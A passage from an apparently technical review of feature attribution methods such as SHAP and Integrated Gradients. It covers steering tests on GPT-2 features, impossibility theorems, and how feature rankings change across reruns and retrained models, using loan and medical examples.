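weight × (average over the 2,000 sentences − average over the 100 background sentences).

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is due to chance. It is typically about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation and is as likely to be negative as positive. In the loan example, income has a weight of 3. If the background applicants earned 0.1 more than the others on average, income would get an average score of −0.3, and another background sample could easily make it +0.3. Even perfect attributions should therefore produce correlations near zero on direction.

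The weights keep their signs, and steering always increases a feature, so a positive weight predicts a positive effect. This explains why the weights did so much better at predicting direction. This result also matches the tabular tests, where measures of sensitivity did better than measures of contribution when features were shifted by a set amount.

The importance correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 may also partly reflect scale. The chance difference tends to be larger for features whose activity varies more, and the experiment steered features with higher typical activity by larger amounts. Both could make the same features look important. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried steering by equal amounts, but only on 20 features, which is too few to settle this. In one version of the experiment, SHAP's importance correlation was 0.241 for all 116 features but −0.083 for a random 20. Averaging absolute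 scores, as is usual for global rankings, would have been a fairer test.

Scores for single sentences avoid the averaging problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero one at a time in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores and with the global averages. The correlations below include only features that were active in the sentence.

| Probe | Importance, local | Importance, global | Direction, local | Direction, global |
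| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Network | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Local scores were better than global scores on direction for both probes. About 87% of the features' values are zero, so an active feature is usually above its average and its contribution has the same sign as its weight. Global scores do not reliably keep that sign. Their correlations may be clearly negative rather than near zero because every sentence shared the same background sample, so one unlucky draw could affect all 100 results in the same way.

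Among active features, the local scores ranked importance no better than the global ones. They had seemed far better when inactive features were included (0.414 against −0.269 for the linear probe), but most of that advantage came from distinguishing active features from inactive ones, since setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. For the network probe, the global ranking was significantly better than the local one. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that averaging preserves information about which features matter consistently.

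They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature changed by the edit above a random other feature 79% of the time (chance is 50%). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time. They conclude that attribution methods detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. But the added clause was always at the end of the sentence, where the probes read the features, while the deleted word could be anywhere. Position could explain some of the difference, and adding the clause at the start would test this.

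For the network probe, the attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the steering effects. Their rankings correlated at 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and Gradient×Input. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly warn against treating such agreement as evidence of fidelity. Part of it may be shared error, since all three methods used the same background sentences and so were affected by the same chance differences.

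### What still needs testing at scale

The algebra from linear models applies fully to linear probes, however large the underlying language model is. The steering results show that the advice to match the test to the quantity also holds. But these image and text studies don't test whether SHAP matches true contributions as closely as Carmichael and Scheirer found on tabular data, because none of them compares attributions with a known feature ranking of a large network.

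Researchers could measure KernelSHAP's sampling error directly by dividing each image into 16 regions instead of 80. There would then be only 65,536 coalitions, so they could run the image classifier on all of them and compute exact Shapley values for the chosen baseline. Comparing these values with KernelSHAP's estimates would show how much of its poor result on VGG-16 comes from sampling and how much from the baseline or the test.

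These studies also don't compare independent with conditional filling on the same image or language model. The choice may matter more for images and text than for loans, since neighbouring pixels and words predict each other well. The results on GPT-2's internal features come from one small model, one layer and one task, and may not hold for current language models, which are far larger.

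## What do the theorems rule out?

A theorem can establish whether an attribution method works for a whole class of models, while an experiment shows only whether it works on the models tested. Three groups of researchers have proved results that seem to show that popular attribution methods fail, but each group required the scores to meet a different condition.

### Predicting small changes

Potyka and colleagues require scores to predict how the output responds when the input changes slightly. If sᵢ is the score of feature i and hᵢ is the change in that feature, then

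f(x + h) = f(x) + Σ sᵢhᵢ + e(h),

where e(h) is the error of the prediction. In a smooth model, this error goes to zero with the change even if the scores are nonsense, because a tiny change barely moves the output. The definition therefore requires the error to vanish faster than the change, so that e(h) divided by the size of h also goes to zero. Potyka and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable model, the gradient meets this requirement and no other list of scores does.

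The gradient meets this condition by the definition of differentiability, and no other list does. Suppose the gradient g and a second list s both meet it. If only feature i changes, by a small amount h, the two lists predict changes of gᵢh and sᵢh, so their errors differ by (gᵢ − sᵢ)h. Dividing this difference by h leaves gᵢ − sᵢ, which does not depend on h. But both errors divided by h go to zero as h does, so gᵢ and sᵢ must be equal.

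For the function x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x₁ is 2 and the Integrated Gradients score for x₁ is 2/3. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0201. Multiplying the change in x₁ by the gradient gives 0.02, an error of 0.0001, while multiplying it by the Integrated Gradients score gives 0.0067, an error of 0.0134. If the change in x₁ is ten times smaller, the gradient's error is a hundred times smaller, but the Integrated Gradients error is only ten times smaller.

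Yet both methods rank x₁ first here. The theorem is about the sizes of the scores, so it doesn't imply that only the gradient can rank features correctly by sensitivity. If every slope were multiplied by five, the scores would no longer meet the theorem's conditions, but their order would stay the same.

Potyka and colleagues add that the gradient's error becomes negligible compared with that of any other method. This is true when only one feature changes and the methods disagree on it, but not for every combination of changes. If a method's score is 1 too high for income and 1 too low for savings, raising income and savings by the same amount cancels the two mistakes, so the method's error equals the gradient's.

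A weaker condition concerns only the signs of the scores. If a feature has a positive score, raising it slightly must raise the output and lowering it slightly must lower the output, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient satisfies this condition, and any method that satisfies it can never give a feature the opposite sign to its slope. But the condition doesn't apply to features that score zero, so a method that scored everything zero would pass. A stricter version also requires that small changes to a feature that scores zero leave the output unchanged, and no method can satisfy it for some models. For example, an anomaly detector's output might rise whenever a reading moves away from 0 in either direction. At a reading of 0, any score would violate the stricter version, whether positive, negative or zero.

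These definitions assume that attributions should measure sensitivity, so even exact contributions can fail them, as income's −1.2 does in the loan example. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that one could quantify a feature's impact in other ways. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value starts from conditions that describe contributions, so the two uniqueness results don't conflict.

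### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from the scores alone. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent filling have both properties. When the model is such a sum, a complete and linear method must score each feature as its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline data.

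The paper treats the user's problem as a statistical hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly more income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and answers by applying a rule to the attributions, such as "raise" whenever income has a positive attribution. The rule can be judged by how often it is right when the output rises with income and how often it is right when the output falls, with each rate measured on the model where the rule does worst. (Statisticians call these rates specificity and sensitivity, but this sensitivity is unrelated to a model's sensitivity to a feature.) Always answering "raise" gives rates of 1 and 0, and flipping a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5. According to the theorem, no rule's two rates can add up to more than 1 if the class of possible models is rich enough.

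Three models with income as their only feature show why. The applicant has an income of 1, and the two background applicants have incomes of 0 and 3. Each model's output is linear between the values in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | At 3 | Contribution | Slope at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
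| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | −2 | 1 |

Income's contribution is 1 in both models A and B, but a small raise helps the applicant in A and hurts them in B. Models A and C are identical for incomes up to 1.5, yet income's contribution is positive in A and negative in C, even though C's output rises with income everywhere.

The proof generalises this construction. For any behaviour near the input, the function can be changed further away until its average over the baseline data produces any desired score. This requires some baseline data outside the neighbourhood, where the changes can affect the average, and a model class that contains such functions. Neural networks of moderate size can represent them, but linear models can't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

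The plain gradient tells A and B apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output responds to a feature, provided the change is small enough. How small depends on the model, which limits the gradient's advantage. Two networks can both be flat at the applicant's exact income, while above that income one rises and the other falls. For a change of fixed size, no rule based on the gradient beats guessing in the worst case either. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that gradients can fail beyond the immediate neighbourhood.

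Because worst cases may also be rare, they consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope for at least a quarter of these models. For example, with n = 2 and baseline data that have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

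However, the proof assumes that the baseline data average zero, a condition missing from the proposition. With a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. When the baseline is close to the input, a contribution is nearly the slope times the distance between them, so anyone who must use SHAP or Integrated Gradients for questions about small changes should pick a nearby baseline.

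### What happened on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether the output was higher on average after raising the feature than after lowering it, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of other features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method was much better than guessing.

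Part of this failure probably comes from how the test used the scores. For the first question, it treated a higher score as stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model, a feature's contribution has the opposite sign from its weight whenever the feature is below its baseline value. Dividing the contribution by the feature's difference from the baseline would recover the weight exactly. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. This is expected because no value lies below the minimum, so the score has the same sign as the average slope. Dividing by the difference doesn't solve the problem in general, though, because A and B in the table have the same contribution and the same difference, so their scores would still be equal.

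Their advice is to define the question precisely and then run the model. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try n random values in that range and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, they put the chance of detecting a change of ε somewhere in a range of δ at

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give a 92% chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs. But a lender who wants to know how an extra $5,000 of income would change the model's output for one applicant needs only one more run, far fewer than KernelSHAP needs to explain that output.

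Some users have made the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, whereas eligibility criteria are on-or-off choices, but other work shows that the inference is unsafe for on-or-off features too.

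### An irrelevant feature in first place

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began this work with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They judge scores by a criterion from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) proves that the relevant features are also exactly those that belong to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Altering the prediction therefore never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

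In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Software with this rule might flag a loan application if nobody has reviewed it yet and exactly one of three documents looks inconsistent. For an unreviewed application with three consistent documents, the output is 0. The consistency of all three documents is enough to guarantee this output whether or not anyone has reviewed the application, and no smaller set of features is enough. The documents are therefore relevant and the review status is irrelevant.

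To compute Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang define the value of a set of features as the average output over all combinations of the other features' values, each equally likely. The review status is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in the order, so its Shapley value is the average of the four changes below.

| Documents already known | Average output before adding review status | After | Change |
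| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

That average is 11/64, or 0.172. The same calculation gives each document −0.120, so the irrelevant feature ranks first by absolute size. Learning that nobody has reviewed the application doubles the expected chance of a flag while a document is still unknown, but makes no difference once all three documents are known. The Shapley value averages over all these stages, whereas relevance depends on what is enough to guarantee the prediction.

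Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the review status plays no part in keeping or changing this prediction, whatever the sign of its SHAP value. A defender of SHAP could point out that the two signs differ here, since the review status pushes towards a flag and the documents push against it. But Marques-Silva and Huang also find functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

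They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. Counted by input instead of by function, the rate is about 10%, and an irrelevant feature ranks first for only 0.2% of inputs. Most of these functions don't resemble trained models, but Huang and Marques-Silva found the same kind of reversal in two published decision trees. It occurs for 19.7% of possible inputs to a tree that uses medical symptoms and 16.8% of inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. These rates count every combination of values equally, including some that may never occur.

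*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that reversals occur for functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives general constructions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The proofs are sound, but they don't show that SHAP miscalculates contributions. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an older claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a Shapley value of zero. With independent filling, that holds for a feature the model never uses, but the review status does affect the model's output for other applications, those with one inconsistent document.

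The gradient doesn't track relevance either. At x = 2, the plateau function has a slope of 0, yet x is relevant because lowering it below 1 changes the output.

### Changing the value of a set

Marques-Silva and Huang at first called Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) instead attributes the problem only to the way SHAP assigns a value to each set of features, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position. Their main repair gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, then computes Shapley values as usual. In the review example, each document gets 1/3 and the review status gets 0, which satisfies the criterion.

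*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a milder repair, which values a set of features by how often the prediction stays the same when the other features vary. It corrects the ranking in a two-feature example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The output is 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), only x₁ is relevant, but its ordinary Shapley value is 0, because adding x₁ raises the average output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second. The irrelevant x₂ gets 0.25. The repair gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.

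However, the repair fails on the review example. The prediction there is 0, so the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same is one minus the average output. The repair therefore only reverses the signs of the old scores, and the review status still ranks first.

The stricter repair always satisfies the relevance criterion, but it can fail to distinguish features by importance, which is what most users want from a ranking. For the loan score 3a + 2b + c, fixing any two features still lets the third change the output, so only fixing all three guarantees exactly the same output. Each feature therefore gets 1/3, regardless of its weight or the applicant's values. Allowing the output to vary within a tolerance can give the features different scores, but the ranking then depends on the tolerance and on the range of values each feature may take.

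Computation is a further obstacle. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had already argued that a quickly computed repair was unlikely, because for some classifiers ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute but deciding which features are relevant is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases. Létoffé and colleagues now estimate the repaired scores with a program called nuSHAP. For complex models, it checks only a sample of the model's outputs to decide whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, so the guarantee is no longer strict.

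They compared its top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the highest ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0 on one of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which overstates the disagreement on the smallest datasets. The programs estimate different quantities, so the disagreement isn't evidence that SHAP estimates its own badly.

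Huang and Marques-Silva reported in 2023 that, in their first experiments, using a single baseline instead of an average over all combinations made the problem more common.

### Slopes and complete attributions

The results of Potyka and colleagues and of Bilodeau and colleagues both divide the methods into those that measure slopes and those that give complete attributions. Integrated Gradients is in the second group with SHAP because it is complete, even though it uses the model's derivatives. LIME on raw features is in the first group with the gradient.

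No method can produce complete scores that depend only on the model's slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this by Srinivas and Fleuret for piecewise linear networks. Within one linear piece, the slopes are constant, but the output changes with the input. Complete scores must add up to the output minus a fixed baseline value, so they must change even though the slopes don't.

Integrated Gradients doesn't reliably measure slope even without the multiplication by distance, which Agarwal and colleagues left out. With a baseline income of 0, their version would give models A and B the same score of 1, the average slope between 0 and the applicant's income, even though B slopes downward at the applicant's income.

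This division does not cover relevance. A denied applicant may ask which facts would have to change for an approval. The answer is one or more minimal sets of changes, which neither a list of slopes nor a complete attribution is certain to contain. An exact search can find these sets for a small decision tree, but for a large network the lender may only be able to try a limited number of changes. Those trials can prove that a particular change would work, but not that no smaller one would.

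## How far do rankings change when the method is rerun or the model retrained?

If the ranking changes when a method is rerun on the same model, the change comes from the method, because the model's own feature order is still the same. Retraining can change that order, so the old and new rankings may each be right for the model they describe.

### Rerunning a method on the same model

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients on a fixed grid of points and TreeSHAP with fixed background data make no random draws, so they return the same ranking each time they are rerun. KernelSHAP's ranking can vary because it may evaluate only a random sample of coalitions, and because it usually fills in absent features from a random sample of background rows.

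The choice of background rows alone can reorder features, as the loan score 3a + 2b + c shows. Suppose an applicant has savings b = 1.45 and years at address c = 3, so the contributions relative to the average applicant are 2.9 and 3. The mean of 100 random rows typically differs from each feature's true mean by about 0.1 standard deviations, so the savings score varies by about 0.2 from run to run and the score for years at address by about 0.1. If the features are uncorrelated, the difference between the two scores varies by about 0.22, more than twice the true gap of 0.1. Savings therefore ranks above years at address in about a third of runs, although each score typically moves by only 3% to 7%. Reducing that share below 2.5% would take about 1,900 background rows.

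In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reversals happen on real data. They used four datasets and five kinds of model, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For each test case they ran KernelSHAP five times with 100 background rows, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials, and compared all ten pairs of runs. When the rows were drawn at random, the top three features for the FT-Transformer changed in 24% to 30% of comparisons on three datasets and in 49% on Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments.

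Many of these changes could be swaps between third and fourth place, so Hwang and colleagues also looked at the leading feature. For each case, they defined the consensus leader as the feature with the highest average absolute score over the five runs. CTE, the method in the last row of the table, picks background rows to resemble the full training data.

| Dataset | Background rows | Consensus leader ranked first | Two runs had different leaders | Five runs not unanimous |
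| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | Random | 96–97% of runs | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | Random | 96–97% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random | 70.2% | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | CTE | 80.3% | 32.0% | 62.0% |

For two thirds of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, five runs on the same model did not all rank the same feature first. These figures are for the FT-Transformer only.

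Hwang and colleagues contrast this with the Euclidean distance between the scores, which hardly ever exceeded their threshold for substantial disagreement. They call this an illusion of stability. But the threshold was very lenient on Give Me Some Credit. It was about 0.125 by their formula, while explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used the whole training set. A distance below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of stability on this dataset. The counts of how often the top-ranked feature changed don't depend on the threshold.

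The experiments also help separate noise from the choice of background rows from noise from the sampling of coalitions. Hwang and colleagues let KernelSHAP try up to 1,024 coalitions, which covers every coalition of the ten features in Give Me Some Credit. The reordering there must therefore come from the background rows, and it shrank when more rows were used. With 1,600 rows, the top three changed in 19% of comparisons instead of 49%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows removed almost all the changes. German Credit has 16 features and so 65,536 coalitions, more than KernelSHAP could try. Even with all its training rows as background, the top three still changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, so the likely cause is the sampling of coalitions.

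Replacing the random rows with 100 K-means cluster centres, a common shortcut, removes most of the variation. But the centres are a different baseline from the full training set, and for a nonlinear model they can give a different ranking from the one most users would want. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training set in 89% of comparisons using K-means and 6% using random rows. Conditional SHAP also left some variation, and on Diabetes two runs still ranked different features first in 5% to 6% of comparisons.

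Some reversals come from large errors in the scores rather than from near-ties. One applicant in German Credit had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk. One run of KernelSHAP put credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in the top three, and another put savings, checking account status and credit history there. Over five runs, the score for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. This case is extreme, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs. But a lender that ran KernelSHAP only once couldn't tell whether an applicant's ranking was stable.

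### Differences that are not noise

Some stability tests change the input slightly instead of rerunning the method, as Agarwal and colleagues do in OpenXAI. A change in the ranking is then harder to interpret, because the correct scores may have changed too. If the applicant's savings rise from 1.45 to 1.55, their contribution rises from 2.9 to 3.1 and correctly overtakes years at address. The gradient stays at 3, 2, 1, so it would look more stable than SHAP on any linear model. On the plateau function, SHAP would look more stable, because between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 the gradient drops from 1 to 0 while the contribution relative to zero only moves from 0.99 to 1.

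Two global rankings based on Shapley values can also differ without noise. The usual one, which *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses, sorts features by their mean absolute SHAP value. Another sorts them by Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of the model's output. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCIR* that such methods measure different quantities and needn't agree. In the loan example, the rare bankruptcy flag comes last by mean absolute contribution but first by Shapley effects, if the features are independent. Anyone comparing rankings from two programs should check that both use the same summary before concluding that either is unstable.

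### Retraining with two nearly identical features

Retraining reorders features most easily when two of them carry almost the same information, which statisticians call collinearity. Suppose repayment outcomes follow 3a + 2b + c plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 5, and a lender fits a linear regression to n = 1,000 applicants. If income and savings have a correlation of ρ and neither is correlated with years at address, the difference between their estimated weights has a standard deviation of

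√(2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))).

When income and savings are uncorrelated, the estimated difference between their weights has a standard deviation of 0.22 across fits to new samples of applicants. The true difference is 1, so income almost always gets the larger weight. When the correlation is 0.99, the standard deviation is 2.2, and savings gets the larger weight in about a third of fits. The sum of the two weights still barely varies, at 5 give or take 0.16, so the data determine the pair's combined weight much more precisely than how it is split between them.

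Hwang and colleagues compared the two sources of change by varying either the training seed or the seed for the background rows. Retraining usually changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while changing the background rows had more effect on the two datasets with about 45,000 rows each. A plausible reason is that models trained on more data vary less when retrained, while 100 background rows are just as noisy for a large dataset as for a small one.

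### The Attribution Impossibility

Could one ranking be right for all the models that a training procedure might produce? Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that it often can't. They consider global scores, such as mean absolute SHAP values, and define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model.
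- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of scores that add up to the change in output.)

The proof needs one premise, the Rashomon property, which is that two good models can score the same pair of correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose income scores higher than savings in model A and lower in model B. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so it will be unfaithful to one model. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

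The argument is sound, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer. It is short because the premise contains most of the conclusion, since a single ranking can't match two rankings that disagree. "Faithful" here means only that the ranking follows the scores, so a ranking of badly estimated SHAP values would still qualify. The theorem is therefore not evidence against SHAP or any other method. Its practical importance depends on how often the premise holds.

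Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, the order of the two features differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

A dataset counts as unstable if it has just one unstable pair of features, even if both are near the bottom of the ranking, so the 68% figure doesn't show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. Datasets with more features also have far more pairs. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

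A simulated lending test, which comes closer to what applicants would see, used 10,000 applications and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Across 25 models, 43% of the denied applicants would have received a different main reason for denial depending on which model the lender used.

### When the order flips and when it doesn't

The ranking of correlated features is unstable only when they are also about equally important. In a dataset of breast tumours, the worst perimeter and the worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal scores, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different scores, and their order flipped in 2%. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three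 times as much.

It is less clear how much two features must differ for their ranking to stay stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and true weights that differ by 0.2, one table in the paper gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero. The two simulations may have been set up differently, but neither table is reliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

Some of the reported flips also come from differences in the test data. In the main tumour experiment, each model had its own training and test split, so SHAP explained different tumours for each model, and 37% of all feature pairs were unstable. With one fixed test set, the share fell to 23%.

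Rankings that stay the same across random seeds can still change with the training data. When XGBoost used every row and column for each tree, 50 different seeds produced 50 identical rankings. But when Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 feature pairs were unstable, and the least stable pair flipped about half the time. A lender with a fully repeatable pipeline could therefore still see the order change when it next retrains on updated data.

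### Which results need more than the premise

The 50% flip rate requires symmetric training, which is equally likely to favour either of two interchangeable features. Two independently trained models then disagree on the features' order with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Caraker and colleagues argue that any symmetric training procedure with some randomness must satisfy the premise whenever features are correlated, though they admit that one step is informal. The argument covers only features that are truly interchangeable, which are rare outside simulations.

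Caraker and colleagues' formula for boosted trees rests on even stronger assumptions. It assumes that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that whichever feature the first tree picks keeps a fixed advantage. The favoured feature should then outscore the one it is correlated with by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 when the correlation ρ is 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and add a correction factor fitted to the data, but for depth 3 the ratio barely depended on the correlation. The computer check shows that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that XGBoost satisfies them.

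The impossibility theorem applies to gradient methods as much as to SHAP, because its proof doesn't depend on how the scores are computed. In the regression above, the gradient is the list of weights, so it reverses exactly when the weights do. Caraker and colleagues name Integrated Gradients among the scores the theorem covers, but report no experiment with a gradient method.

Their closest test used KernelSHAP on 20 small neural networks trained on the tumour data, and 87% of the feature pairs were unstable. To check how much of this was sampling noise, they reran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed network, with new background rows each time. With 50 rows, 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows, 4% were, so most of the instability came from retraining. This agrees with what Hwang and colleagues found on small datasets. A gradient method would avoid the sampling noise but not the differences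 between networks.

### Averaging over retrained models

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues give up ranking every pair of features. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them, and reports features as tied when the evidence doesn't show which ranks higher. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, DASH reduced the flip rate for correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%.

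An exact tie requires interchangeable features and a perfectly balanced set of models. In practice the averages nearly always differ a little, so the user needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues use

Z = |mean difference in score| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M),

where M is the number of models, and treat a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96. A low Z may only mean that M is too small. If the average gap is Δ and its standard deviation between models is σ, then getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models.

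For the perimeter and area of the tumours, this comes to about 120 models. Averaging 10 models left the flip rate at 45%, no better than a single model, and averaging 25 left it at 30%. The paper reports a flip rate of zero with 50, but presumably this is because the experiment had only 50 models to draw on, so every average of 50 contained the same models and gave the same ranking. The paper's formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% for averages of 50.

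The short program published for the method changes only the random seed from one model to the next. XGBoost's default settings use every row and column, so the seed makes no difference. Someone who ran the program as printed would average 25 copies of the same model and see no instability. To differ, the models need random subsets of rows or columns, or new training samples.

More seriously, an average over retrained models describes no particular model. Averaging 25 reruns of KernelSHAP on one model brings the scores closer to that model's ranking, whereas averaging over 25 retrained models brings them closer to what the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose a lender has deployed 3a + 2b + c, and retraining would equally often give 2a + 3b + c. The average is then a tie between income and savings, even though the deployed model is more sensitive to income. Caraker and colleagues recognise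 the distinction and, for debugging, suggest single-model SHAP values with a warning. But they also recommend the average for credit denial notices, which seems to conflict with the CFPB's requirement that the reasons describe the factors the lender actually scored.

A lender could avoid the mismatch by deploying a combined model that averages the 25 models' outputs. With the same background data, the combined model's SHAP values for each applicant equal the averages of the 25 models' signed values, so the averaged explanation would describe the model in use.

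Sengupta and colleagues handle near-duplicates differently, scoring each feature by how much information it adds about the model's output beyond what related features provide. The score shows clearly which features are redundant, but it can be a poor guide to which ones the model relies on. If income and savings were exact copies, neither would add information beyond the other, so both would score zero even if the model used little else.

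### Reporting only the order that the evidence supports

The Z statistic can be used on reruns of a fixed model as well as on retrained models. In the near-tie between savings and years at address, 25 runs with 100 background rows each would reduce the uncertainty in the difference from 0.22 to about 0.045, usually enough to detect the gap of 0.1. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the range of ranks for each feature and how often it made the top three. For the German Credit applicant with the two unrelated explanations, no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. The lender should take more samples rather than report a six-way tie on that basis, because the model has a definite order for a fixed baseline.

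Kim and colleagues add standard errors to a global SHAP ranking, but these describe uncertainty in the slopes of a linear summary fitted to the top-ranked features. A small standard error for a slope doesn't show that the feature's rank is stable.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, compute intervals showing how far SHAP values could move if the training data had contained a few more cases of unknown class. Each leaf of a decision tree predicts the share of its training cases that belong to the target class. If two such extra cases land in a leaf with 20 positives out of 60, its prediction could range from 20/62 to 22/62, or 0.32 to 0.35. In a leaf with 2 positives out of 6, it could range from 0.25 to 0.5. With the splits held fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so a program can quickly find the placement of the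 extra cases that moves it most.

The table shows the three largest scores, ignoring sign, for a patient whom a decision tree predicted not to have diabetes. Its intervals show how far each score could move if two cases were added. The worst-case interval is for cases that land in the leaves where they change the scores most, and the average-case interval is for cases spread over the leaves at random.

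| Feature | SHAP score | Worst-case interval | Average-case interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133–0.141 | 0.135–0.138 |
| BMI | 0.130 | 0.122–0.135 | 0.128–0.131 |
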